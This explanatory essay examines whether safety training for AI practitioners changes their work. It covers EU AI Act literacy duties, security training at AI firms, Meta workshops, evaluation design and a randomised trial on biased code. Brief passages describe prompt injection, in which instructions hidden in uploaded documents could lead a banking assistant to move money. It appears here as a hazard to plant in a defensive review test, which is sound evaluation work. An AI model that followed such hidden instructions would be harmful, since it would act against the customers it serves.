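# Does safety training for AI practitioners work, and does targeting it at subgroups help?

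## What safety training for AI practitioners is and what "effective" means

Safety training for AI practitioners is teaching meant to make people whose job is to build, test, review or deploy AI systems better at finding, judging and reducing the risks of those systems. Engineers also use the term for a different activity, adjusting a model so that it refuses dangerous requests. A course can be popular and produce good test scores without changing how anyone works afterwards.

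### The trainees and the courses

The trainees have very different jobs. Some are engineers and researchers at companies that develop large models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Others build software on models sold by other companies, such as a bank's developers who turn a language model into an assistant for customers. Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses before hostile outsiders do, and reviewers decide whether a product may launch. People who hope to work in AI safety also take courses, often before anyone has hired them. Companies have also begun to employ specialists in "responsible AI", the industry's term for fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and found designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts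 who work on it full time.

Safety training for AI practitioners falls roughly into four kinds of course. One is the compliance module, which covers what the law and the company's own rules require. *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's Federal Network Agency (the Bundesnetzagentur), outlines such a module in three stages. The first covers the basics of data and AI, with general risks taught through use cases or role play. The second covers the technical and legal aspects of the particular systems an organisation uses, and the third is training specific to each role. Employers may depart from this guidance.

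In a case workshop, people work through a situation together. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) describes one that the researchers ran at a machine learning conference. Facilitators took groups through a scenario about a hypothetical organisation that develops AI products, and the groups identified which of its practices already helped responsible AI work and which ordinary company structures happened to protect that work. The workshop served the researchers' study as much as the participants, whom the researchers describe as highly self-selected and already interested in the subject.

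Technical courses teach practical computer skills. *AI Technicians* (Savelka, Kultur and colleagues, 2025) describes a course that Carnegie Mellon University built with the US Army, which trained 59 Army employees over four years. Trainees learn cloud administration, Python programming, data engineering, and how to deploy and evaluate AI components, all through projects with unlimited automatic feedback. The course isn't about safety, but a technical safety course has much the same form and teaches people to test for dangerous behaviour instead of building data pipelines.

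Security training is the kind that newspapers covered in 2026. *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by India's Mint, describes what OpenAI teaches its staff. Employees are told not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on their laptops on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaning or kitchen staff are compromised. In one scenario, a stranger with a child at a playground makes small talk with an OpenAI employee and turns out to be a spy. Some sessions cover agents who offer sex or romance, and staff get reminders on Slack. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. All this comes from unnamed people familiar with the sessions, and the reporters had no information on whether staff became more careful.

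Security training only partly fits this definition because its main purpose is to protect a company's secrets. It counts as safety training to the extent that it prevents model theft, since a thief would get the model without the developer's safeguards.

### Why employers offer it

Companies run the security sessions because they fear theft. In the week of the Journal's story, federal authorities charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio through a device behind a conference-room television, though his lawyer pointed out that the charge concerned a recording statute and not trade secrets. Companies have also spent on the problem in other ways. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). The Army's motive was simpler: it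 needed technicians and could not wait for universities to produce them.

Organisations in the European Union also have a legal duty under Article 4 of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. It concerns "AI literacy", the skills and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks and possible harms. The original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required organisations to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The European Commission then proposed making this voluntary, and the Parliament resisted, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026). The compromise, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy"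 of their staff and of others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf, but not to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The legislators relaxed the duty because, they said, a strict one did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms most.

One requirement is unchanged. Employers must still act "taking into account their technical knowledge, experience, education and training", where "their" refers to the staff, and must still consider the context of use and the people on whom the system will be used. Employers must therefore consider differences between their staff, but they could do so and decide that one course is enough. Bundesnetzagentur goes further and holds that no single solution fits all, but it cites no evidence about results.

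The duty falls on "providers", who develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and "deployers", who use one professionally. The bank in the example above would normally be both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's line-by-line mark-up, shows that the amended Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. On a plain reading, researchers at a model developer, who make the earliest decisions about a model, may do much of their work outside the Act.

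Compliance is also fairly easy to show. The Bundesnetzagentur does not require a certificate or a set format. It recommends that organisations record the type, content and length of each measure and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results. It also recommends regular evaluation. But because an employer can meet the literal requirements of Article 4 with a good attendance list, one who wants safer systems needs a stricter test.

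### From the course to the harm avoided

A developer at the bank might attend a course on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. For the course to prevent harm, she has to learn how the attack works and act on that knowledge, perhaps by proposing that the assistant should never move money without a person's approval. Her team then has to build it that way, and someone has to attempt an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

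Training fails at the first step if the practitioner already knew the material, or if the course convinced her that the subject matters without teaching her any skill. Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness (recognising that an issue exists and is relevant) from knowledge (the concrete skill to address it) and attitudes (how much weight people give the issue against speed or accuracy). They found that awareness had clearly grown since 2019, but many practitioners still lacked training and expertise. If a course ends with a questionnaire on whether participants now consider AI risk important, it measures awareness, which was already improving.

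The second step, from knowledge to decisions, depends heavily on the employer. Some practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities", which left little room to look for harmful biases before anyone complained. In finance, healthcare and human resources, organisations required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Training can't give developers the time or permission to do this work. Employers' incentives can also encourage good practice. At some companies, good documentation of model evaluations now counts towards people's performance targets, and they keep doing it although it is laborious.

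Other people stand between a practitioner's decisions and the system. The developer's proposal may go to a manager who has promised a launch date, or into a document that nobody is responsible for. Deng and colleagues report both unclear responsibility for documentation and trouble keeping it current while models change quickly. Whether the finished system causes an incident is also largely out of the practitioner's hands. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of incidents with AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf) into three types: factors in the system itself, such as dangerous material in its training data; factors in the context, such as a prompt injection; and cognitive ones, such as the agent misunderstanding a request. An assistant may face a new attack or never be attacked at all, however carefully it was built.

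Losses at the joints multiply. If 80% of trainees learn the material, half of those act on it and half of their proposals reach the product, the course has changed the work of one trainee in five, and that is before asking whether any attacker turned up. (The figures are invented, but none of them is pessimistic.)

A workable definition is that safety training is effective if it improves a practice outcome, which is a measure of what people do at work or in a realistic task, compared with what the same people would have done without it. The purpose of the training is to prevent harm, but serious incidents at a single firm are usually too rare to use as a measure. Knowledge is easy to test, but it is too indirect a sign of whether training prevents harm.

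### Compared with what?

The last clause of that definition is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the same people both with and without the course. Evaluators usually compare them before and after it instead.

Suppose a company has 400 engineers, and in January 40% of them file a risk assessment before they launch a feature. The company runs a safety course in February, and by June 60% file one. But in March the company also added a reminder to its release software, and in April a competitor's chatbot caused a scandal. Attributing the full increase of 20 percentage points to the course ignores the effects these other events may have had.

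Now suppose that in February the company had run a randomised trial, offering the course to 200 engineers chosen by lot and not to the other 200. In June, 60% of the first group file an assessment and 55% of the second. Both groups saw the reminder and read about the scandal, and any difference between them in keenness or experience is due to chance. The average effect is the mean difference in the outcome between the people who received the offer and those who did not, which here is 5 points. The other 15 points would have come without the offer.

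Random assignment removes systematic error but not chance error, which shrinks with more participants. With 200 engineers in each group, chance alone often produces gaps of around 5 points, and the true effect in this example could plausibly lie anywhere from about minus 5 to plus 15. In a before-and-after comparison, the scandal would still bias the result even with 40,000 engineers.

Real programmes have this problem too. Savelka and colleagues tested their Army trainees at the start and end of each semester and report consistent improvement across four years in performance, knowledge and confidence. But over those years the Army went from choosing trainees more or less at random to selecting people likely to succeed, the content changed, and the course grew from 16 weeks to 32. Savelka and colleagues warn that the four rounds are not directly comparable. The trend may reflect better teaching,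 better students or both.

Before-and-after tests are useful when little else could explain the change. If someone cannot write a Python program in January and can in May, after sixteen weeks of lessons, the lessons are the obvious explanation. The method fails when many other things affect the outcome, and attitudes to AI risk are an extreme case. One researcher in the review by Deng and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023, and they described a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Any course given in between would have looked successful on a before-and-after test of that attitude.

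One more distinction matters when people can decline. Say that only 100 of the 200 engineers who got the offer turned up. The 5 points are then the effect of the offer, spread over people who came and people who did not. If nobody without an offer got into the course, and the offer changed nothing for those who stayed away, all of the gain belongs to the half who attended, and the effect of attending is

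5 points ÷ 0.5 = 10 points.

The second condition can fail, since an invitation from a manager to a course on risk assessments is itself a reminder to file them.

Comparing attenders with absentees can overstate a course's effect, because engineers who accept the invitation may already be more likely to file assessments. Suppose 75% of attenders file assessments in June, against 45% of absentees, but 65% of the attenders would have filed without the course. The true effect on attenders is then 10 percentage points, a third of the 30-point gap. An employer who cannot compel attendance should care about the effect of offering the course. Someone choosing between two courses will want the effect of attending, though that effect describes people who chose to come and may differ for people required to attend.

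### One course or several

An average effect can hide differences between subgroups, which are parts of the workforce defined before the training by role, experience or an earlier test score. Suppose half of the 200 engineers with an offer are recent hires and half are veterans, and the offer raises filing by 10 points among the recent hires but has no effect on the veterans. The average effect is still 5 points. Subgroups should be defined beforehand because someone who divides the results in enough ways afterwards will almost always find a group that seems to have gained.

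Uniform training gives everyone the same course, while targeted training differs by subgroup. Targeting takes two forms. Selective enrolment offers the course only to some subgroups. In the example, offering it to just the 100 recent hires would produce the same ten extra risk assessments as offering it to all 200 employees, and would save the veterans a day. Tailored training gives everyone a course but varies the content or method. This produces more assessments than the standard course only if some other version leads the veterans to do more of them, and the standard course's failure to do so is no evidence that such a version exists. Many employers target unintentionally by letting people volunteer, and may end up training those who need it least.

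The studies that could settle such matters for AI practitioners are scarce. Of the 161 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments. Someone who has to commission this training, or judge its results, therefore faces four questions, and can answer only part of them from research on AI companies:

1. Does safety training change what AI practitioners do at work?
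2. Does targeting it at subgroups improve on one course for everyone?
3. What have randomised trials of training in other workplaces shown?
4. How far does a result measured across firms apply to individual people, or to a different organisation?

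## Choosing the outcome and measuring it

An employer can judge a course by what trainees thought of it, how confident they feel afterwards, how well they do on a knowledge test or a realistic task, the quality of their later work, or the number of incidents their systems cause. The choice matters because a weak measure can make almost any training look effective.

### Six measures, ranked

Ranked by how much they help an employer decide whether a course worked, best first, the measures are:

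| Measure | Cost | How people can game it | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scored realistic task | An hour or two per trainee, plus experts to write and mark it | Passing the task around; flagging everything | Trainees can find and judge risks when someone asks them to |
| 2. Quality of real work (risk assessments, evaluations, bug reports) | Expert marking and access to confidential files | Writing for the marker; filling in forms after the decision | Trainees work differently on the job |
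| 3. Knowledge test | Low, and a computer can mark it | Teaching the answers | Trainees know the material |
| 4. Incidents | Low to count, high to investigate | Not reporting them | Systems cause less harm, if there are enough incidents to compare |
| 5. Self-rated confidence | A few minutes each | Giving the answer the employer wants | Trainees feel more able |
| 6. Satisfaction | A few minutes each | An entertaining teacher | Trainees liked the course |

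Each result needs a comparison group before anyone can credit it to the course.

Incidents come fourth, even though the training is meant to prevent them. They are rare at any one firm, and they may seem to increase after a good course because people who have learned to recognise them report more.

Real work is the second choice of outcome because it is hard to mark, although it is closer to the aim of the training than any test. Engineers assess different products, so when a risk assessment is thin, a reader often can't tell whether the author missed a hazard or the product had few. With a set task, the employer who wrote it knows which hazards it contains.

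People can also complete paperwork without doing the thinking it is meant to prompt. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" is short for responsible AI), spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and completed only the part that helped with her immediate task. Another team filled in its risk templates retrospectively, solely to show clients that it had complied. An employer who only counted completed templates would have missed this. Fairness testing can mislead too. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding the metrics, then picked some to justify their model.

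In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), 15 groups took a short course in which they discussed the ethics of technology design with AI agents. Their survey scores for noticing ethical issues and for reasoning about consequences rose by 1.43 and 1.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), very large gains for any kind of teaching. Answers to the survey's questions were also consistent enough with one another to pass the usual statistical check, but that check doesn't show whether a designer with a higher score builds anything differently.

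### Strong awareness, weaker practice

The best evidence on how far awareness and practice can differ comes from developers who build products on other companies' models. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of these developers, surveyed 86 through a site for paid research participants, and sorted 874 entries from a public AI incident database by type of failure.

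The survey respondents rated the importance of eight safety concerns, from harmful output to private data in training sets, on a five-point scale, with averages from 4.21 to 4.56. They then rated how much priority they gave to eight safety practices on a four-point scale, from "I don't do this at all" to treating it as a critical task, with averages from 2.86 to 3.25. Because the scales have different lengths, the raw numbers exaggerate the gap. On a 0 to 100 scale, the averages are 80 to 89 for importance and 62 to 75 for practice.

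That is a moderate gap, but there are reasons to think the true one is wider. The developers reported their own practices, and Gao and colleagues included in the survey only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Only five of the 18 interviewees mentioned reading up on a model's known risks before adopting it, and three mentioned examining the content of datasets. The survey therefore left out both practices, and the finding that developers neglect these early steps comes only from the interviews.

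Self-reports also miss differences in quality. One interviewee's team tested safety by picking some questions at random and checking that the answers looked safe. Another team used automated scoring and sent the low-scoring answers to people for review. Both teams could truthfully report in a survey that they test their models.

The incident analysis suggests that practitioners underrate some risks. Respondents gave the lowest importance score, 4.21, to irresponsible or unintended use, such as relying on a system for decisions it was never built to make. This appears in 270 of the 874 incidents, or 31%. The content of the data used to adapt a model got the highest score, 4.56, but problems with it appear in only 66 incidents. However, outsiders rarely see data problems, so a public database will undercount them, and the people surveyed did not necessarily build the systems in the database.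 The comparison is therefore a poor basis for blaming these developers, though it is a good guide to what a test should include.

None of this measured knowledge directly, but it shows why a knowledge test is not enough. Among respondents, 86% agreed that gaps in technical knowledge were an obstacle, but 83% said the same of staff shortages, 79% of unclear safety policies and 74% of a lack of money and time. A course could close the knowledge gap completely and every trainee could pass the test, but the other three obstacles could still prevent any change to the product.

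### How researchers have evaluated responsible-AI tools

Responsible-AI tools, such as checklists, documentation templates, fairness-testing software and workshop guides, have a longer record of evaluation than practitioner training does. Like training, they are meant to change how practitioners work, so the way their makers have checked for that change is a fair indication of how the field usually measures it.

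*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) started with 243 tools, removed 98 that were out of scope or unavailable, and chose 27 of the rest for variety. It then reviewed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of those tools. Most evaluations examined whether people could use the tool, usually in small studies away from ordinary work. Only four publications discussed whether a tool was effective. Two of those studied what they called initial effectiveness, one in a classroom and one across a series of pilot workshops, both unlike a product team working to a deadline. Because the tools were chosen for variety, four in 37 is not a precise rate for the whole field.

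Evaluators often confuse whether a tool works under good conditions, which a laboratory study can show, with whether it has any impact when people use it at work. In many of the studies, one person used the tool alone, although teams build AI systems. A practitioner may find a documentation template easy to use in such a session and then fail to persuade a manager to allow time for it. Ease of use can even do harm if it leads people to trust a tool's output too readily.

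Later reviews have found little improvement. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 226 tools and found that the creators of only 82 (36.3%) reported any check on whether the tool was usable or effective, even counting hypothetical case studies. (They give the number without any check as 151, but 226 less 82 is 144, which also matches their percentage.) *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a more serious attempt. The researchers piloted an assessment framework on two real systems and interviewed experts. They treat usability and effectiveness as separate questions and describe their evidence on both as initial.

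### The workshops at Meta

The same pattern appears in the most fully described training course for practitioners at a large AI company. Meta's responsible AI team asked researchers at New York University to develop workshops for its staff, and *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* (Stoyanovich, Kreis de Paula and colleagues, 2024) reports how they went.

A pilot in 2022 had four one-hour sessions. About 20 people came to the first and far fewer to the last. Participants asked for more discussion and for cases closer to their own jobs, so the 2023 version had two two-hour sessions, with half the time spent on cases in small groups. The first case was about automated delivery of housing advertisements, which can discriminate against disadvantaged groups. The second was about software that removes toxic comments. Groups listed the people each system affected,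 the benefits and harms to each, and ways to reduce the harms. To provoke argument, some groups received a handout that favoured the system and others received one that criticised it. At the end, participants wrote their own cases.

The teachers had no access to Meta's internal systems, so they used public examples. Participants repeatedly said they had too little time to work on reducing harms, which is arguably the part an employer most wants.

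Before the workshop, 38 people completed a survey: 12 engineers or research scientists, 10 designers, nine project managers, four legal or policy advisers and three content specialists. Just over half of those at the first session returned for the second, and 16 people completed surveys both before and after the workshop. Their average rating of their own knowledge rose from 4.84 to 6.94. All 16 said they were motivated to apply what they had learned.

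The people who stayed liked the workshop and felt that they knew more, but these results can't show that it improved anyone's work, or that participants knew more by any standard but their own. The 16 began with almost the same self-rating as the full group (average 4.88), so they weren't unusually confident at the start. They may still have been unusually keen, and people who got nothing from the first session had a good reason not to return. Stoyanovich and colleagues call their paper an experience report and note that it covers one company and that they could not follow participants over the longer term.

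The researchers also observed behavior closer to practice. Participants used the concepts more in the last exercise than in the first, and got to the conflicts between different people's interests sooner. But by then they had spent about an hour and a half on similar exercises, and nobody scored their work against a fixed standard.

Because demand was high, the organisers ran the workshop twice in quick succession, which would have allowed a better measure. They could have randomly assigned people to the two runs and asked everyone to analyse the same unfamiliar case after the first run and before the second. People waiting for the second run would then have been a comparison group, without any extra teaching. This would have measured what participants could do, although with 38 people only a large difference would have been distinguishable from chance, and some busy staff might not have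 accepted their assigned date.

### A task with planted hazards

Many practitioners review systems before launch, and an evaluator can turn this task into a test by hiding known faults in the material. Some studies already measure something similar. In *Farsight* (2024), 42 people who prototype AI products at a large American technology company tried a tool meant to help them foresee harms. Nahar and colleagues recorded how many categories of harm practitioners identified and how long they spent looking. Counting harms is a start, but a simple count gives a long list of far-fetched harms a higher score than a short list of serious ones.

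For the bank whose developers are building an assistant for customers, the evaluator writes a review pack about a fictional assistant. The pack has 20 numbered parts covering, for example, the assistant's permissions, data sources, test results and monitoring plan. Eight parts contain a hazard and 12 are sound. One hazard is that the assistant can transfer money without a person's approval. Another is that it reads documents that customers upload, and nothing stops it from following instructions hidden in them. A third might be that the test results look good only because the tests reuse examples from the training data. Some of the sound parts should look alarming, such as a delete function that can delete only the assistant's own drafts. Trainees get 90 minutes to decide which parts they would block and to explain why.

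If all the hazards come from the course's examples, the test measures memory, so at least half should be new to the trainees. Judging by the incident database, several should involve customers or staff relying on the assistant for things it was not built to do. The pack should also avoid famous datasets, because anyone who has seen them before knows what to look for. Berman and colleagues found that studies kept using the same few public datasets, including COMPAS, a set of criminal risk scores known for disputes about racial bias. Two or three experts who did not write the pack should then review it without being told what the hazards are. They will probably find a hazard that the author included by accident, and miss one that is too well hidden to be fair.

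The evaluator should finalise the scoring rubric, which defines what counts as finding each hazard, before anyone takes the test. For the part on uploaded documents, an answer should earn credit if it explains how a hidden instruction could reach the assistant, but not if it only says "security concerns". Even an honest evaluator who writes the rubric after reading the answers can easily come to favour the ones that sound like the course.

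For the same reason, the scorers must not know who has taken the course. Removing names is easy, but trained people may reveal themselves by using the course's vocabulary. Asking for short answers in plain words helps. Asking the scorers afterwards to guess who had the training also helps, because guesses much better than chance show that they could tell. Two scorers should also mark the same sample of answers separately, to check whether they interpret the rubric the same way. When Gao and colleagues classified incidents, two of them worked through two practice rounds of 50 before reaching an agreement score of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

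A trainee who flags all 20 parts will find every hazard, so the score has to count false alarms:

score = share of hazards found − share of sound parts wrongly flagged

A careful reviewer who finds six of the eight hazards and wrongly flags three of the 12 sound parts scores 75 − 25 = 50. Flagging everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, the same as flagging nothing. Suppose the course mainly frightens people, and afterwards this reviewer finds seven hazards but wrongly flags nine sound parts. The score falls to 87.5 − 75 = 12.5, although a count of hazards found would show an improvement.

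It is safer to weight missed hazards and false alarms equally and report the two shares separately, so that managers can see how many needless investigations come with each extra hazard caught. An employer may want to give false alarms half the weight because a missed hazard is much worse, but then someone who flagged everything would earn 50 points.

Everyone should take a second test some months later, including the people who have not had the course, because a test on the last afternoon mostly measures what trainees remember from that morning. The second test needs a new pack, so half of the participants should take pack A first and half pack B, and then swap. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty between the packs will look like learning or forgetting. The employer should schedule the later test in working hours and follow up with everyone in the original groups, including people who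 never attended the course. At Meta, nearly half of the participants had dropped out by the second session, and the comparison is of little use if only the enthusiasts return.

Even a well-made task has a large limit: it shows what people can do, not what they usually do, because people who know they are being tested look harder than they would just before a launch. An employer who has the budget should therefore also take a random sample of real risk assessments from trained and untrained staff, and have experts mark them without knowing who wrote them. The mark should depend partly on when the assessment was written, with no credit for one written after the launch, even if it is good.

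## Experiments with people who build AI systems

Unlike the surveys and workshops described so far, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial that measured practitioners' work. In 2019, researchers at Columbia University gave about 400 machine-learning engineers the same programming task, randomly varied the help each received, and measured the errors in their programs. The help was a reminder or a short technical paper, which is much less than a course, and the only risk studied was unfair prediction.

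### One job, four groups

Every engineer had to write a program that predicts people's mathematical ability from biographical details like those on a job application, and then apply it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The data came from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a standardised mathematics test, so Cowgill and colleagues knew the real score of everyone the programs assessed. Employers who use hiring software rarely have such complete data, because they don't see how the people they rejected would have performed.

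About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the job counted as graded homework. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The rest were freelancers from an online platform, who averaged 3.89 years of experience. Cowgill and colleagues report that the 60 freelancers made up 20% of the sample, but 60 out of 400 is 15%. The reported total of 8.2 million predictions, at 20,000 per engineer, would also require about 410 engineers, not 400.

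The freelancers matter because they most resemble the staff an employer would train. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) planned for 264 students and 200 freelancers when they registered the trial, also under the title *Biased Programmers?*. The trial had only 60 freelancers, about 15 in each of its four groups, which is too few to show whether working professionals respond to help differently from students.

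| Group | Training data | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data only | Unrepresentative sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Unrepresentative sample | The same reminder, plus a jargon-free paper on correcting for such samples |

In the registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua call the unrepresentative sample a "dataset of convenience". It contained people who fit the stereotype of who is good at mathematics, so it was biased against women. A program trained on such a sample will underrate women in the wider population. Companies can end up with data like this unintentionally, since a firm that has hired few women for technical jobs has few records of women who did those jobs well.

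The researchers scored every program on a representative set of people, so engineers who corrected for the flaw could expect a better score. Students had to reach a threshold of accuracy to pass and could earn extra credit beyond it. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned students to the higher or lower threshold and to the larger or smaller reward. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. Few product teams have such an incentive. If a bank tests its software on the same skewed records it used for training, a developer who corrects the skew will probably make the test results look worse.

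Cowgill and colleagues checked for unfairness by comparing predictions with real scores and by giving the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender. An engineer could pass the second check perfectly by deleting the gender column. Only the comparison with real scores would show whether the program still underrated women because of other details on an application that partly reveal gender, such as a career break.

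Students on the same bootcamp also talk to each other. Cowgill and colleagues adapted the design to deal with cheating and leaks between the groups. Any remaining leak, such as a student passing the technical paper to a friend assigned only the reminder, would have made the groups look more alike than they should.

### What better data and a reminder achieved

Cowgill and colleagues found that the training data caused most of the bias. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs. They also worked longer on them and responded more strongly to the incentives, and Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of the benefit of better data to this extra effort. They argue that an hour of work achieves more with good data, so engineers have more reason to work longer. The one-third figure is less certain than the total effect because the data was randomly assigned, while engineers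 chose how long to work. The random incentives help with this problem because they gave some engineers a reason to work harder that was unrelated to their ability.

For an employer, this result favours improving the data over training engineers. However, the researchers chose how skewed the sample would be. They describe the skew as realistic, but the data would have explained less of the bias if the sample had been less skewed. And developers who build on another company's model, like those Gao and colleagues surveyed, usually can't change its training data.

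The reminder made the programs more accurate but did little about the bias. That is possible because errors have two components. For any set of predictions,

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

Bias is the average error, or how far the predictions are too high or too low overall. Variance measures how widely the individual errors scatter around that average. Cowgill and colleagues found that the reminder mainly reduced the variance.

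A reminder could reduce the mean squared error of engineers' programs without reducing their average bias against women. As a hypothetical example, suppose that without a reminder, the programs underrate women by 15 points on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The mean squared error is 15² + 20² = 625. If the reminder cuts the standard deviation to 12 but the programs still underrate women by 15 points on average, the mean squared error falls by 41%, to 15² + 12² = 369.

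Suppose a firm interviews anyone with a predicted score of 260 or more. A woman whose true score is 270 gets a predicted score of 255 on average, with or without the reminder. If the errors follow a bell curve, she has a 40% chance of an interview with the less accurate programs and a 34% chance with the more accurate ones, because she needs a prediction at least 5 points above her average and the reminder made those rarer. An employer who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the reminder had fixed the bias.

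Perhaps a warning about bias reduces scatter instead because it makes engineers check their work more carefully in general, for example by testing a program on data they held back, without showing them how to fix the particular flaw. This is a guess, but it fits the distinction Deng and colleagues draw between awareness and skill.

Cowgill and colleagues published these findings in a four-page workshop summary that gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and refers readers to a longer manuscript for the numbers. If the draw split the engineers evenly, each group had about 100. Chance alone could then easily produce a gap between groups of up to about 0.28 standard deviations in either direction, or somewhat less if the researchers adjusted for earlier performance. A reminder costs so little that even an effect too small for this trial to distinguish from chance would justify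 it, but an employer should want more from a full-day course.

The engineers also received the reminder together with the assignment, so the trial can't show whether they would have thought of biased data on their next project without a reminder. Employers can avoid this problem by repeating the reminder, for instance in the software engineers use to release a product. A course is harder to make effective, because engineers have to remember it weeks or months later.

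### Guidance that most engineers did not follow

The technical paper covered ways to correct for an unrepresentative sample. One standard method is to give more weight to people from groups that the sample underrepresents. If women with science degrees make up 6% of the population but only 2% of the sample, the engineer counts each of them 6 ÷ 2 = 3 times. Another method creates artificial examples of people from those groups. Both are easy to get wrong. If the sample contains only a handful of such women, large weights let one or two unusual people sway the predictions, which increases the variance. If it contains none, weighting can't help.

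Engineers who understood the guidance reduced the bias in their programs. But most did not follow it, which led to worse programs than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written in the registration that programmers might not understand the techniques, might ignore them or might implement them incorrectly.

This comparison does not show that the guidance works, or that an employer only has to get people to use it. Participants were randomly assigned to receive the paper, but not to understand it. Those who understood it may have differed from the rest in other ways, just as people who attend a course may differ from people who stay away.

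Suppose that each group has 100 engineers, of whom 30 are highly skilled. Skilled engineers write programs that underrate women by 10 points, the others write programs that underrate them by 20, and the paper makes no difference to anyone. The average in the reminder group is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 points.

The average bias in the guidance group is also 17 points. But only the skilled engineers understand the paper, so those who understand it have a bias of 10 points, well below the reminder group's 17, while those who don't have a bias of 20, worse than the reminder group. Both published findings therefore appear even though the paper has no effect.

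Because engineers were assigned at random, the fair comparison is between everyone who received the paper and everyone who received only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues' wording could refer to this comparison or to one between the engineers who ignored the advice and the reminder group. If the whole group given the paper did worse, the paper did harm on average, which is a more interesting result than engineers ignoring it. Engineers who ignored the paper should have done about as well as those who never had it. If those given the paper did worse, they may have lost working time reading it, or tried the correction and applied it incorrectly.

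An evaluator might estimate a course's benefit to attendees by dividing the average effect by the share who attended. The same calculation gives the wrong answer for a paper if the paper harmed those who didn't use it. Suppose 30% of engineers apply the guidance and cut their bias by 10 points, while the other 70% become 2 points more biased. The average reduction in bias is 3 − 1.4 = 1.6 points. Dividing by 0.3 gives 5.3 points, about half of the true benefit to those who applied it.

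A better way is to test everyone's understanding of sampling problems before random assignment, then compare skilled engineers who received the paper with equally skilled engineers who did not. If the paper helped only the skilled engineers, an employer might reasonably give it only to them, or write a simpler version for the others. Cowgill and colleagues tested neither policy.

The low uptake is informative, whatever effect the paper had on those who used it. Most of these engineers did not follow the paper, even though it was short, free of jargon and written for the exact flaw in their data, they had it when they needed it, and their grade depended on accuracy. Developers on a product team usually get more general advice, get it further from the moment of use, and have a deadline. But they also have colleagues who can review their work and explain a method, which students doing individual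 homework mostly lack. I lean towards expecting lower uptake at work, but this trial did not measure it.

### Who wrote the biased code

Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased code than others. Engineers who showed little bias on an implicit association test did not write less biased code either. Researchers use the test to infer unconscious attitudes, here about gender and careers, from how quickly people sort words into paired categories.

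The lack of a difference is more convincing for some of these groups than for others. Women made up 29% of the sample. A simple comparison of about 116 women with 284 men has a margin of error of about 0.22 standard deviations, so it would probably have detected a large difference but could have missed a modest one. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino. If "minority" refers to them, the comparison could have missed even a fairly large difference.

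These findings concern who writes biased code, but an employer deciding whether to target training needs to know who improves with help. Men and women could write equally biased programs and still respond differently to a reminder. The trial was too small to settle whether they do. With about 29 women and 71 men in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the reminder's effect on women and on men would be about 0.6 standard deviations. The result on implicit bias is indirect evidence against one popular kind of course, which tries to make systems fairer by changing engineers' unconscious attitudes. It is indirect because nobody in the trial tried to change those attitudes.

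Demographics did matter in another way. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar prediction errors, and the pattern was clearest for gender: two men's errors were more likely to go together. An employer can use this by averaging the predictions of two programs. If both have the same error variance and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then

variance of the average's errors = variance of one program's errors × (1 + *r*) ÷ 2.

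If two programs' errors each have a variance of 100, averaging their predictions lowers the variance to 90 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and to 70 when the correlation is 0.4. Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging across genders improved performance, although no individual engineer had become better. Averaging can't remove an error that both programs share, so if both underrate women by 15 points, the average will too.

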